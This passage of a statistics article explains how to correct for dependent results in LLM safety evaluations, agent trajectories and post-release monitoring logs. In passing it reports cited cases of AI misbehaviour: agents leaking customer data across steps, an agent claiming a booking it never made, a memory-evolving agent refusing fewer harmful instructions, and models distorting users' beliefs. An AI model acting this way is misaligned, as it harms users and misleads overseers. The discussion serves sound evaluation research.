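Safety evaluations are especially likely to contain groups because, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes, their authors generate prompts from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families. The paper cites the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, which reported four responses more harmful than a fixed refusal among 328 prompts. If the prompts were independent, the exact 95% interval would extend to 3.1%. With a design factor of 3.7, the 328 prompts would count as 89 independent ones, and the upper limit would be about 6%.

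Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, tested whether prompts cluster by meaning. They converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computed the Hopkins statistic, which is near 0.5 for randomly scattered points and near 1 for tight clusters. The 15 sets of prompts scored between 0.61, for copyright requests in HarmBench, a collection of harmful prompts, and 0.90, for history questions in MMLU. A set of attacks from the security-testing tool Garak that hide instructions inside other text scored 0.88.

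The model then fitted to the answers gives more useful evidence of correlation than similar wording, which does not prove that results are correlated. On four Garak sets and two small language models, the number of prompts was 1.3 to 5.6 times the estimated number of independent clusters. This ratio overstates the design factor unless all results in a cluster agree, because a second answer from the same cluster usually adds some information. The method also changes the score, because it gives each cluster equal weight whatever its size. For one combination of attack and model, the average fell from 0.31 to 0.26.

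Questions generated from a common source can be nearly redundant. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests advice on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions per underlying rule. Results on questions from the same rule had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.91 across 30 models, which gives a design factor of about 40. Accounting for this correlation widened the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, and the thousands of questions provided only as much information as about 130 independent ones.

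These figures are for single scores. In a paired comparison, the item-by-item differences are often much less correlated. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) computed their correlation within the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, for nine pairs of models with neighbouring ranks. The median correlation was only 0.001, but with about 859 questions per subject this still gave a design factor of 1.88. Two pairs had factors of 6.7 and 31.5 because particular subjects accounted for most of the gap between the models. These factors apply only if the 14 subjects are treated as a sample of many more, rather than as the whole target.

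In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four models answered 120 prompts five times each, and answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258. The design factor for comparing different prompts was 5.9, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones for that purpose. When comparing models, the shared prompts improved precision, so multiplying the variance by 5.9 would have adjusted it in the wrong direction.

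### Several answers to the same item

Repeated answers or ratings for the same item form the most strongly correlated groups. Zhang and Martinez, in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open-weight models to judge whether a response matched a reference answer. Each model rated 250 items ten times under three versions of the prompt. In the subset with equal numbers of right and wrong responses, the correlation between ratings of the same item was 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Across all the data, treating the ten ratings as independent would typically make the standard error 2.7 times too small.

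More ratings from the same grader hardly reduce grading error. The effective number of ratings is $N/[1+(N-1)\rho]$, which approaches $1/\rho$ as $N$ grows, so at a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$ even unlimited ratings are equivalent to only two independent ones. A developer will usually reduce the error more by using a different grader than by asking the same one again.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, show how much the target matters when there are repeated answers. They gave 99 programming problems to 16 models, five times each for each of two prompts. For GPT-4.1, which solved 59.6% of them with the more detailed prompt, the same 495 results gave three different 95% intervals:

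| Method | Width of the interval |
|---|---|
| All 495 results treated as independent | 8.6 points |
| Problems treated as a sample from a wider population | 18.2 points |
| These 99 problems only | 4.1 points |

Treating all the results as independent is wrong by a factor of about two in either direction. The correlation between answers to the same problem ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 across models, and about 80% of problems were solved either every time or never. Unlimited repetition would narrow the interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most, compared with a single run. These numbers come from one set of problems at a low sampling temperature, so a safety evaluation with more variable answers could benefit more from repetition.

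The estimated long-run variance depends on the order in which repeated answers run. Suppose that each item receives five answers with a correlation of 0.74. The design factor for a wider population is $1+4\times0.74\approx4$. If the five answers run back to back, the long-run variance includes this correlation. If the developer makes five passes through the items, the answers to one item are a whole pass apart. Each of Hounyo and Kim's first four waves then takes five values that sum to zero at those positions, so the item's effect cancels. The estimated factor is 0.26, about a fifteenth of the correct one.

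The factor of 0.26 happens to be right for a fixed set of items. To draw conclusions about any wider set of items, the analyst should first average the scores of the answers to each item and treat these averages as the data, as Miller recommends. The analyst still needs a clustered or long-run variance to account for the remaining dependence between items.

### Time of day

Repeating one item for months is a direct way to look for changing conditions, because the item's difficulty stays constant. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same multiple-choice physics task ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025, collecting 6,930 answers. Scores ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25 and averaged 0.632, with no significant upward or downward drift.

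Tschisgale and Wulff averaged the ten scores at each time point and split the variation in these averages into cycles. Six cycles were significant, with periods of 7.3 and 5.5 days and 30.9, 21.0, 9.6 and 8.6 hours. Together they accounted for 20.3% of the variance in the averages, and their fitted sum varied by 14 percentage points from lowest to highest. None had a period of 24 hours. They interpret the pattern as a daily rhythm that changes over the week, possibly because providers save computation when demand is high.

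Much or all of the pattern could be noise. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, so the average of ten independent answers would have a variance of 0.0068 even if nothing changed over time. The published figures imply that the averaged series had a total variance of 0.0069, which leaves very little for real cycles. The 5% significance threshold also applied to each of the 87 frequencies separately, so chance alone would produce about four significant ones. By a rough calculation, the same procedure would attribute about 15% of the variance of pure noise to cycles.

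Two other studies found no effect but could not have detected a small one. Zhou and colleagues ran each problem five times and compared average pass rates by run label, 1 to 5. The rates differed by at most 0.8 points with one prompt and 1.4 with the other, neither of which was significant. But all the requests for a given model and prompt went into one batch job, and the provider could process them in any order. Zhou and colleagues point out that run 1 therefore did not necessarily come before run 5, so the comparison cannot show whether pass rates drifted over the hours of the job.

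In *Agents of Discovery*, Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues (2026) repeated a particle-physics task with a GPT-4.1 agent on five days, including a weekend. The model responded faster at the weekend, but its average performance stayed fairly stable. But with 16 attempts per day, a difference between two days must be about as large as the standard deviation of single attempts to have an 80% chance of being detected.

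A change of model version can have a much larger effect than the time of day. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked the accuracy of several OpenAI models over time. After OpenAI changed the version behind its GPT-4o endpoint on 20 November 2024, the model's prediction error differed from its average by as much as 43%. A developer's own checkpoint does not change like this, but an outside model that grades the answers might. The developer can avoid a jump in the scores partway through a run by keeping the grader on one version, or by storing the answers and regrading them all if the version changes.

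### Infrastructure effects

Evaluations of agents depend on the computer where the agent runs programs and installs software, as well as on the model. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment that ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, with the same Claude model, tasks and software for running the agent. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it exceeded its memory or processor allowance, and the most generous had no limit.

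The success rate was 6 percentage points higher without limits than under the strictest setting (p < 0.01). Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%, which explains only part of the gain. Raising the limit to three times the specification cut errors to 2.1% without significantly changing the success rate, because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by another 1.6 points and raised the success rate by almost 4 points, because the agent could use methods that need a lot of memory. On SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, five times the baseline memory raised scores by 1.54 points.

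*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, reports that repeated runs of an agent on one setup also differ, by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Infrastructure differences add to this variation. If each checkpoint runs under its own fixed infrastructure setting, the setting shifts the scores of the whole run, and the long-run variance does not include this shift. It does include the bursts of errors that occur when many active tasks compete for memory and crash.

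Anthropic also lists the number of tasks running at once as a possible influence. It says that pass rates seem to vary with the time of day, probably because response times do, but it has not measured this effect. It recommends running evaluations at several times and on several days to average out such effects. When two checkpoints are being compared, interleaving their runs removes more of these effects from the comparison.

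Crashes can make a model look safer, because an agent that crashes before it does anything harmful may count as a pass. If the true failure rate is 20% and crashes happen at random, a run with crashes on 5.8% of items would show a failure rate of 18.8%, and one with crashes on 0.5% would show 19.9%. Recording a crash as a missing result and repeating the item avoids this bias. Leaving such items out is riskier, because the remaining ones may not be typical. According to Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure issues. The 23 missing problems could move the overall score by up to 4.6 points.

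Benchmark maintainers have started to fix these problems in the benchmarks themselves. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) revised 28 tasks for version 2.1, and pass rates rose most on tasks that had failed because of changes in outside software, unsuitable resource limits or unclear specifications. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set resources and gave every task eight hours, which reduced time-outs and errors. Using the same scoring rules and resource limits for both checkpoints improves the comparison more than any later statistical correction.

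### When run order is a time axis

A long-run variance can account for changing conditions only if neighbouring results come from neighbouring times. That is true when a developer runs one item after another, but most evaluations run many items in parallel. Suppose each of 1,000 items takes 30 seconds. Run one at a time, they take more than eight hours, and a five-minute server problem affects about ten of them. With 50 running at once, the run takes ten minutes and the same problem affects half of the items. No choice of $K$ lets the developer estimate the effect of such a long disturbance from one run. Effects that last longer, such as those of the time of day, shift the scores of the whole run. The faster the run, the more the developer has to rely on interleaving or on repeated runs at different times.

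Parallel processing can also create groups. If 50 machines handle 20 items each, and results from the same machine have a correlation of 0.05, the design factor is 1.95. Each machine's items are spread over the whole run, so the long-run variance misses nearly all of this correlation, as it does after shuffling. The developer should record which machine handled each item and cluster by machine.

The analyst should sort results by the time each item started. Many systems save results as they finish, which puts quick answers first. Refusals are often short and detailed harmful answers are long, so failures would cluster towards the end of each stretch of parallel work. At the end of a run, this can look like a rising failure rate even if conditions never changed.

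Retries cause a similar problem. If the system retries failed requests after all the others, the run ends with the items whose requests failed, which may be unusually long or difficult. The developer should record the number of attempts for each item and the time of the attempt that produced its score. Retrying an item soon after it fails keeps the order closer to the original.

If a run includes pauses, items the same number of steps apart can be different lengths of time apart. To compare chatbots with the APIs of the same models, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent at most 150 queries in three hours and waited two hours after reaching a provider's rate limit. At that pace, their 858 general-capability questions took at least 15 hours, and two consecutive questions could be seconds or hours apart. The lag-1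 correlation then doesn't describe dependence over any one time interval. A test based on session averages is better if there are enough sessions. In a batch job, the processing order is unknown, so run order gives no information about time. Zhou and colleagues recommend recording a time for each request or interleaving the requests.

When the time order is good but the items also form groups, the standard error has to cover both. If the items ran in random order, the long-run variance captures the changing conditions and the clustered variance captures the groups. Each also includes the ordinary variance, which the analyst subtracts once:

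$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\bar y)=\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}_{\text{cluster}}+\frac{\hat\Omega}{n}-\frac{s^2}{n}$$

With a factor of 3.7 for the groups and 1.5 for changing conditions, the combined factor is 4.2. This estimate has no simple t-threshold. A more convenient design keeps the items of each group together and puts the groups in random order, so that one long-run variance covers both sources and the usual threshold applies. But a short grader fault can then affect one whole group and look like a weakness on that topic. The developer can check for this by rerunning the suspicious group at another time.

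## Agent trajectories

An agent works on a task by running a command, reading the output, and choosing the next command until it finishes or gives up. A trajectory is the complete record of one attempt at a task. Anthropic also calls this record a transcript or trace, and distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, an agent may report that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation.

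### Scores per step and per trajectory

A grader can score every step or give the whole trajectory a single score. Suppose 60 trajectories of 50 steps contain 30 unsafe steps in total, so the unsafe-step rate is 1%. The share of trajectories with an unsafe step is 50% if those steps fall in 30 different trajectories, but only 5% if they fall in three.

Step scores can also miss the harm. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) ran a Claude Sonnet agent on 40 simulated workplace tasks and collected 357 trajectories. In a typical failure, the agent reads customer records, saves them to a file and emails a summary that still contains personal data. Each step looks acceptable, but together they leak data. A language-model judge that saw one step at a time caught 52.6% of the trajectories with a violation and flagged 38.2% of the safe ones. A monitor that tracked the most sensitive data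 and the most powerful tool used so far caught 94.7% and flagged 11.8%. The comparison favours the monitor because much the same rules produced its inputs and the labels. The test set was also small, with only 72 trajectories.

Trajectory scores and step scores can also rank models differently. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which has step labels for 1,000 trajectories, the model that completed the fewest tasks had a relatively high share of correct steps. A developer who wants to know how often an agent causes harm should usually score trajectories. Step scores are useful for finding where unsafe behaviour begins. They also give many more data points, which can tempt developers to test them as if they were independent.

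### Why steps do not form one stationary series

A long-run variance requires a series with a stable mean and stable dependence between steps. Trajectories joined end to end do not form such a series, because the agent starts each task with a fresh context. The last step of one trajectory and the first step of the next are adjacent in the file but otherwise unconnected.

An agent's error rate can change as the context grows within a trajectory. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a table of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running total, one word per turn. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn but became less accurate on later turns. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier turns with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower when the history contained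 more errors, so one mistake makes later mistakes more likely. Models that reason before they answer did not show this effect, so it may be weaker in current agents.

The mix of trajectories also changes from early steps to late ones, because trajectories end at success, failure or a step limit. Suppose an agent has a constant failure probability of 1% per step on half of the tasks and 10% on the other half, and each trajectory stops at its first failure. The average failure probability falls from 5.5% at the first step to 2.2% after 20 steps, because most trajectories on the harder tasks have already ended. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) makes the same point about analyses in which agents seem to become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Comparing tasks of different lengths cannot separate changes within tasks from differences between them.

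Some violations, such as leaking information in an email, can't be undone, so Dhodapkar and Pishori treat a leak as a final state. If every later step also counts as a violation, the average over steps depends on how early the leak happened and how long the agent kept working afterwards.

These problems disappear when the trajectory is the unit of analysis. The scores within a trajectory can then follow any pattern, as long as different trajectories are independent. The trajectory is also the natural unit because an evaluation grows by adding tasks. The theory of the long-run variance assumes a series that keeps getting longer, but a trajectory ends when its task does.

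### A worked example

Suppose that checkpoints E and F each produce 60 trajectories of 50 steps, on separate samples of tasks. A fifth of the variance in the step scores comes from an effect that all steps of a trajectory share. The rest comes from a component whose correlation falls to 0.6 of its previous value with each step. Two steps of the same trajectory that are $h$ steps apart then have the correlation

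$$\rho_h=0.2+0.8\times0.6^h$$

A shared effect is plausible because early choices influence everything that follows. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two attempts by one model at the same programming task. The reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time), then differed slightly in wording. One attempt went on to search a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded.

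The design factor is

$$D=1+2\sum_{h=1}^{49}\left(1-\frac h{50}\right)\rho_h=1+9.8+2.3\approx13.1$$

The shared effect adds 9.8 to the variance inflation factor and the fading component adds 2.3, raising it from 1 to 13.1, so the 3,000 steps carry about as much information as 230 independent ones. The lag-1 correlation is $0.2+0.48=0.68$. An analyst who assumed a first-order autoregression would compute a factor of only $1.68/0.32=5.25$, because in that model the whole correlation fades, including the part that lasts for the entire trajectory.

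If 10% of E's steps and 14% of F's are unsafe, the methods lead to different conclusions:

| Method | Design factor used | t-statistic | p-value | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps treated as independent | 1 | 4.78 | <0.001 | 59% |
| Correction from the lag-1 correlation | 5.25 | 2.08 | 0.04 | 21% |
| Long-run variance of all steps, 83 cosines | 9.3 | 1.57 | 0.12 | 10% |
| Long-run variance of all steps, 20 cosines | 12.8 | 1.34 | 0.19 | 5% |
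| Welch's test on trajectory averages | 13.1 | 1.32 | 0.19 | 5% |

In the last row, each trajectory is a group, like the groups of similar items in the previous section, and the test compares 60 trajectory averages per checkpoint.

Longer trajectories would barely help. With 100 steps each, the 60 trajectories would be worth about 260 independent steps. Even with unlimited steps, they would be worth only 300, because the shared effect never averages out within a trajectory. Doubling the number of trajectories to 120, at their current length, would double the equivalent number of independent steps to about 460.

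### A long-run variance for concatenated steps

The third and fourth rows of the table use the cosine estimator on the 60 trajectories placed end to end. The Lazarus rule gives 83 cosines for 3,000 results. The fastest completes a cycle in 72 steps, not much longer than a trajectory, so it averages out much of the variation between trajectories. With 20 cosines, the fastest cycle takes 300 steps, or six trajectories. A cosine this slow hardly changes within a trajectory, so its coefficient is close to a weighted sum of trajectory totals, and the estimate approaches the one from trajectory averages.

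The number of cosines therefore has to be well below the number of trajectories. Even then, the concatenated series offers no advantage if the trajectories are independent, because it provides only 20 degrees of freedom per checkpoint, compared with 59 from the trajectory averages.

The analyst should also group the steps by trajectory before computing anything from them. If all 60 trajectories run in parallel and the log sorts their steps by time, the shared effect cancels as it does for shuffled items, and 20 cosines would give a design factor of about 1.5 instead of 13.1.

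### Trajectories of unequal length

Real trajectories differ in length, and length is related to the result. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed trajectories were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and the benchmark. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found the same for all 19 agents it compared, with gaps of 14% to 112%. This is partly because difficult tasks take longer whatever the result. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others failed, the successful agents instead took about 10% more steps.

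Averaging over steps gives long trajectories more weight. Suppose an agent solves half of its tasks in 40 steps each, with 2% of those steps unsafe, and fails the other half after 60 steps each, with 8% unsafe. The average over trajectories is 5.0%, but the average over steps is 5.6%.

The step average can also change even if the amount of harm stays the same. Suppose one trajectory in five contains a single unsafe action and each trajectory has 50 steps. The unsafe-step rate is then 0.4%. A new checkpoint that reads more files before it acts might take 80 steps and still take one unsafe action in one trajectory out of five. Its unsafe-step rate would fall to 0.25%, although it would be no safer per task.

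Statistically, the step average is a ratio of two random totals. Write $U_i$ for the number of unsafe steps in trajectory $i$, $T_i$ for its length, $\bar T$ for the average length and $G$ for the number of trajectories. Then

$$R=\frac{\sum_i U_i}{\sum_i T_i},\qquad \widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(R)\approx\frac{1}{G(G-1)\,\bar T^2}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left(U_i-R\,T_i\right)^2$$

The variance formula accounts for the random lengths and for any dependence within a trajectory. It is a large-sample approximation and becomes unreliable when a few very long trajectories contain most of the steps. The average over trajectories and the share of trajectories with at least one unsafe step both avoid the ratio.

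### Turn-level tests on conversations

Conversations have the same structure, with turns in place of steps. In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) measured how strongly consecutive turns depend on each other in 202 conversations between people and chatbots. The data include 66 measures for each of 11,639 pairs of a user message and a reply, such as how far the meaning moved since the previous turn. Averaged over conversations, the lag-1 correlation ranged from −0.39 for a measure of change to 0.92 for a running total. Running totals and moving averages are persistent by construction, because each value repeats most of the information in the previous one.

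Schessl then tested whether these measures were related to labels for manipulative behaviour and similar patterns. When the analysis treated turns as independent, 65 of 113 associations were significant after correction for multiple testing. Only 35 remained significant, a loss of 46%, under a procedure that allows for dependence. This procedure requires an association to pass both a test based on an effective sample size and a bootstrap that resamples whole conversations. The effective sample size, which uses only lag-1 correlations, would have kept all 65, so the bootstrap accounts for the entire loss.

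As in the worked example, the lag-1 correlation does not capture what all turns in a conversation share. About 40% of the variation in the manipulation label was between conversations. The most persistent measure had a correlation of 0.19 with this label over all turns, but only 0.02 after Schessl subtracted each conversation's averages.

The 46% does not estimate how many published findings are false, because an association can lose significance just because the stricter test has less power. The data come from four German-speaking users, one of whom supplied 79% of the turn pairs. A language model assigned the labels. It first read a summary of the whole conversation and, for most turns, some of its own earlier labels, which may have made the labels more persistent. Treating undefined values at the start of conversations differently lowers the share of associations that lose significance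 to 36%.

The same procedure removed almost no significant associations from three public collections of human conversations (none of 23 in DailyDialog, none of 11 in MELD and one of 19 in Switchboard). The labels in those collections had lag-1 correlations near or below zero. In a fourth collection, of counselling sessions, resampling whole recordings instead of single utterances made the typical confidence interval 1.7 times as wide, which corresponds to a design factor of about 3.

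The public results are less reassuring for a comparison of average scores. Serial dependence distorts the test of a correlation only if both series are persistent, because the effective sample size is

$$n\,\frac{1-r_xr_y}{1+r_xr_y}$$

where $r_x$ and $r_y$ are the two lag-1 correlations. With 200 turns, a measure at 0.8 and a label at 0.33, this gives 116. For the average of the measure alone, the second series plays no part, and the same 200 turns are worth only 22. A developer who compares average turn scores between checkpoints can therefore have a serious problem with data on which Schessl's correlation tests would hardly change.

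Averages over whole trajectories are easy to test correctly. In a literature search, Schessl found a study of agents giving unsafe financial advice. Its drift measure had a lag-1 correlation of 0.10 on average and up to 0.58, and the study averaged the measure over each trajectory before testing.

### How much one agent varies between runs

Bjarnason and colleagues provide the largest set of evidence on trajectory scores. They tested three models, each with two versions of the software that runs the agent and two sampling temperatures. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 trajectories. The spread of 2.2 to 6.0 points mentioned earlier is the gap between the best and worst of ten runs. For normally distributed scores, that gap averages about three standard deviations, and it grows with the number of runs. The standard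 deviation of single-run scores was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

This spread includes the effects of random word sampling, small differences in how the serving software rounds and batches calculations, and any variation in the tools the agent used. With the temperature set to zero, which should make a model's choices deterministic, the standard deviations were still 1.0 to 1.8 points. Every run used the same 500 tasks, so the spread does not include variation from the choice of tasks.

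The published figures also allow a rough check on whether trajectories from the same run are independent. For two of the combinations, Bjarnason and colleagues report how often the agent solved a task in all of five attempts and in at least one of five. From these rates one can estimate how much the success probability differs between tasks, and then the standard deviation that the run average would have if the 500 trajectories were independent. The estimates are about 1.4 and 1.2 points, and the observed standard deviations were 1.5 and 1.1. There is no sign of a shift that affects whole runs, although ten runs are too few to detect a small one.

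With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between single runs of two checkpoints on these tasks must exceed about 4.2 points to be significant. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that it takes nine runs per agent to detect a two-point difference 80% of the time, and 36 to detect a one-point difference.

Extra runs of the same tasks, like repeated answers to one item, add much less precision to a claim about new tasks. For the first of the two combinations, which solved about a third of the tasks, the standard error for a wider population of tasks would fall only from 2.1 points with one run to 1.7 with ten. The unit of analysis for such a claim is the task rather than the trajectory. *Amplify, Don't Create* (2026) warns against running four models on three tasks and reporting a sample of twelve. *LUCID* (2026), a method for evaluating reasoning, combines all steps and attempts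 from one problem before computing a variance. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* averages the paired differences within each task, then uses a t-distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of tasks minus one.

The effect can be large for safety scores. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's data, the share of trajectories with a violation was 3% for debugging, 4% for system administration, 80% for data handling and 100% for research and communication. Differences between these four categories therefore account for about three-quarters of the variance in the trajectory scores. With about nine attempts at each of the 40 tasks, the 357 trajectories provide at most as much information about new tasks as about 50 independent ones would.

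### Trajectories that share memory or an environment

Trajectories are independent only if nothing passes from one task to the next. Some agents store notes on finished tasks and consult them later. Others work in an environment that keeps files and settings from earlier tasks. In those cases the order of the tasks matters, and the trajectories are serially dependent.

*Speculate with Memory* (2026) used stored experience to predict what an agent would observe next. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, its accuracy was 38.0% when similar tasks were grouped together and 42.4% when the tasks were shuffled. Without memory, the order made little difference. *The Past Is Prologue* (2026) shuffled the tasks from which agents built their memories and then tested each finished memory on the same programming problems. The results varied noticeably with the order, but less so when a controller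 decided which new notes to keep.

The Welch-type HAR test suits the problem well if a task's influence fades, for example because the agent keeps only its most recent notes. The analyst applies the test to one score per trajectory, in run order. For 60 trajectories, the Lazarus rule gives only six cosines, so comparing two checkpoints of this size leaves at most 12 degrees of freedom, for which the threshold is 2.18.

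The test does not suit an agent whose memory keeps growing, because its average score then changes during the evaluation. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a coding agent refused 45% fewer harmful instructions after it had accumulated memory, and the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. If such a rise happened steadily during an evaluation, the average success rate would be 10.6%, which matches neither the initial rate nor the final one. The average would also depend on how quickly the agent learned and how many tasks the run contained.

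To compare the checkpoints themselves, a developer should clear the memory and restore the environment before every task, which makes the trajectories independent again. To measure how safe the agents are after some experience, the developer can let each one build a memory on a fixed set of tasks, freeze that memory, and then score the agent on other tasks. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) similarly measures attack success before and after agents gain experience, with the underlying model unchanged.

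A frozen memory still affects every task in the run. If failure rates vary with a standard deviation of 3 points between memories built from different task orders, a comparison with one memory per checkpoint has a standard error of at least 4.2 points, however many tasks follow. The long-run variance does not include shifts that affect a whole run, so the developer has to build several memories per checkpoint, each from a new order of tasks, and treat the average score with each memory as one observation.

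Agents that talk to each other create the same problem within a single run. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) let eight copies of a model discuss a budget for 30 rounds and measured how their answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire changed. The correlation between agents in the same discussion ranged from −0.08 to 0.13. The largest value gives a design factor of 1.9 for eight agents and would give about 14 for 100 agents. Zheng and colleagues therefore count each discussion as a single observation.

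## Monitoring logs

After a developer releases a checkpoint, a monitor scores its responses to users' inputs. The monitor is a classifier or a second model that flags suspected violations, and the log records when each output and flag occurred. OpenAI, for example, has AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood deteriorated and then assess whether the model behaved badly. Developers will naturally want to know whether the flag rate changed when the new checkpoint replaced the old one.

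A monitoring log is more like the economic time series that HAR tests were designed for than an evaluation is, because its entries have a real time order and can span months. However, it also reflects everything else that changed during those months.

### Patterns in production traffic

Most published data describe requests rather than flags. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest record by number of requests, with 6.12 billion from 314,970 users of a model-hosting platform between April 2025 and April 2026. Throughout the year, traffic was heaviest on weekdays and in the afternoon and evening, Universal Time. Daily volume rose until late summer and autumn and then declined. The median output shrank from a few hundred tokens to fewer than 100, which could lower the flag rate if longer answers are more likely to break a rule.

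The cycle depends on the product. In *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026), students' use of a study assistant peaked at around 11:00 and was highest on Tuesdays and lowest on Sundays. According to *FineServe* (2026), bursts of requests also differ systematically between types of model. A developer should therefore measure the cycles in its own log.

A few clients can send most of the traffic. Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *ServeGen* that 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests to one Alibaba model. A client here can be a whole application with many users. Most of the large clients sent similar requests from hour to hour, but the number they sent varied greatly, and this variation explained most of the shifts in overall traffic. If clients have different flag rates, the overall flag rate will change whenever one of the large clients sends more requests.

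The topics people ask about also change. In the conversations studied in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), one category grew from 34% of the total in January 2025 to 60% in June.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides a rare series of flag rates, from classifiers applied to more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated. The classifiers flagged cases where the model might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The rates rose over the period, sharply around June 2025. High-risk topics had become more common, but the rates within those topics rose too, and according to the paper, a model release cannot fully explain the increase. The users who rate conversations may also have changed.

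### From events to a series

The test needs a regular series, so the analyst first counts outputs and flags in equal periods, such as days. Let $N_t$ be the number of outputs on day $t$, $F_t$ the number of flags, $\bar N$ the average daily volume and $D$ the number of days. The overall flag rate and its variance are

$$R=\frac{\sum_t F_t}{\sum_t N_t},\qquad e_t=\frac{F_t-R\,N_t}{\bar N},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(R)\approx\frac{\hat\Omega_e}{D}$$

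where $\hat\Omega_e$ is the long-run variance of the series $e_t$. Busy days count for more, and a period without traffic contributes zero instead of an undefined rate. The Welch-type test then uses $R$ and $\hat\Omega_e$ from each side of the release.

The alternative is to average the daily rates, which gives every day the same weight. A service might have 30,000 outputs and a flag rate of 0.8% on each weekday, and 10,000 outputs and a rate of 1.5% on each weekend day. The daily rates then average 1.0%, but only 0.88% of all outputs are flagged. The 0.88% figure measures how often outputs break the rules, but growth in weekday traffic would lower it even if each day's rate stayed the same.

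Each side of the comparison should cover whole weeks. If the service above switches checkpoints on a Friday night, its flag rate is 0.80% over the five days before the switch (Monday to Friday) and 0.93% over the five days after (Saturday to Wednesday). The difference comes entirely from the weekend, so it disappears when both sides cover whole weeks. If the release is gradual, the analyst should also leave out days when both checkpoints were in use.

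Dividing a log into shorter periods doesn't add information about slow changes. For 28 days of data, the Lazarus rule gives three cosines with daily periods but 30 with hourly ones, because it depends on the number of periods, which rises from 28 to 672. The fastest of the 30 completes a cycle in 45 hours, so the long-run variance estimate would miss much of any dependence that lasts several days. It would also include the weekly cycle, even though using whole weeks already removes that cycle from the comparison. The analyst should choose the number of cosines from the length of the log in days, however long each period is.

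Bursts of flags from single users need separate treatment. With 20,000 outputs a day, one person who triggers 300 flags in an afternoon raises the four-week flag rate by 0.05 percentage points. The long-run variance accounts for some of this, but one burst in four weeks is too little data to estimate well how often such bursts occur. The share of active users with at least one flag that day is a useful second measure because it counts this person only once.

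### Summing within weeks before smoothing

*Inference in Time Series Models using Smoothed-Clustered Standard Errors* (Rho and Vogelsang, 2020) combines clustering with a kernel estimator. For a daily log, the analyst adds up the deviations $e_t$ within each week and applies declining weights to the autocovariances of the weekly sums. Dividing the result by seven gives the long-run variance of the daily series. The covariance between two days in the same week gets full weight, whereas an ordinary kernel would reduce it.

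Rho and Vogelsang simulated 84 days of results and dropped every weekend, leaving 60 results in 12 five-day weeks. Using 12 clusters, one per week, gave fewer false alarms and more power than using 10 clusters that cut across weeks. Without such a natural grouping, clustering reduced false alarms but also reduced power. For Newey–West weights, the usual bandwidth can be converted from days to weeks, so ten days become two five-day weeks. The thresholds depend on the number of clusters, but an ordinary bootstrap that resamples single results reproduces them well.

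Clustering did not improve the cosine estimator. Low-frequency cosines already capture weekly totals, as they do trajectory totals, so an analyst who uses a few of them can keep the daily series.

### Unemployment and inflation around September 2008

The large reversals that Hounyo and Kim found in US unemployment and inflation data came from a before-and-after comparison of this kind. They split the monthly figures at September 2008, when the financial crisis intensified. Average unemployment was 0.36 percentage points higher after the split, and average inflation was 1.42 points lower.

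| p-value | Unemployment | Inflation | Both jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welch | 0.035 | <0.001 | – |
| Welch-type HAR | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Bootstrap | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 8 blocks | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.42 |

Hounyo and Kim conclude that the shifts are indistinguishable from sampling variation, but this does not show that nothing changed. For unemployment, the difference and the HAR p-value imply a standard error of about one percentage point, roughly six times Welch's, so the 95% interval extends at least two points either side of the estimate. For inflation, it extends at least three. Both intervals include changes that economists would consider large.

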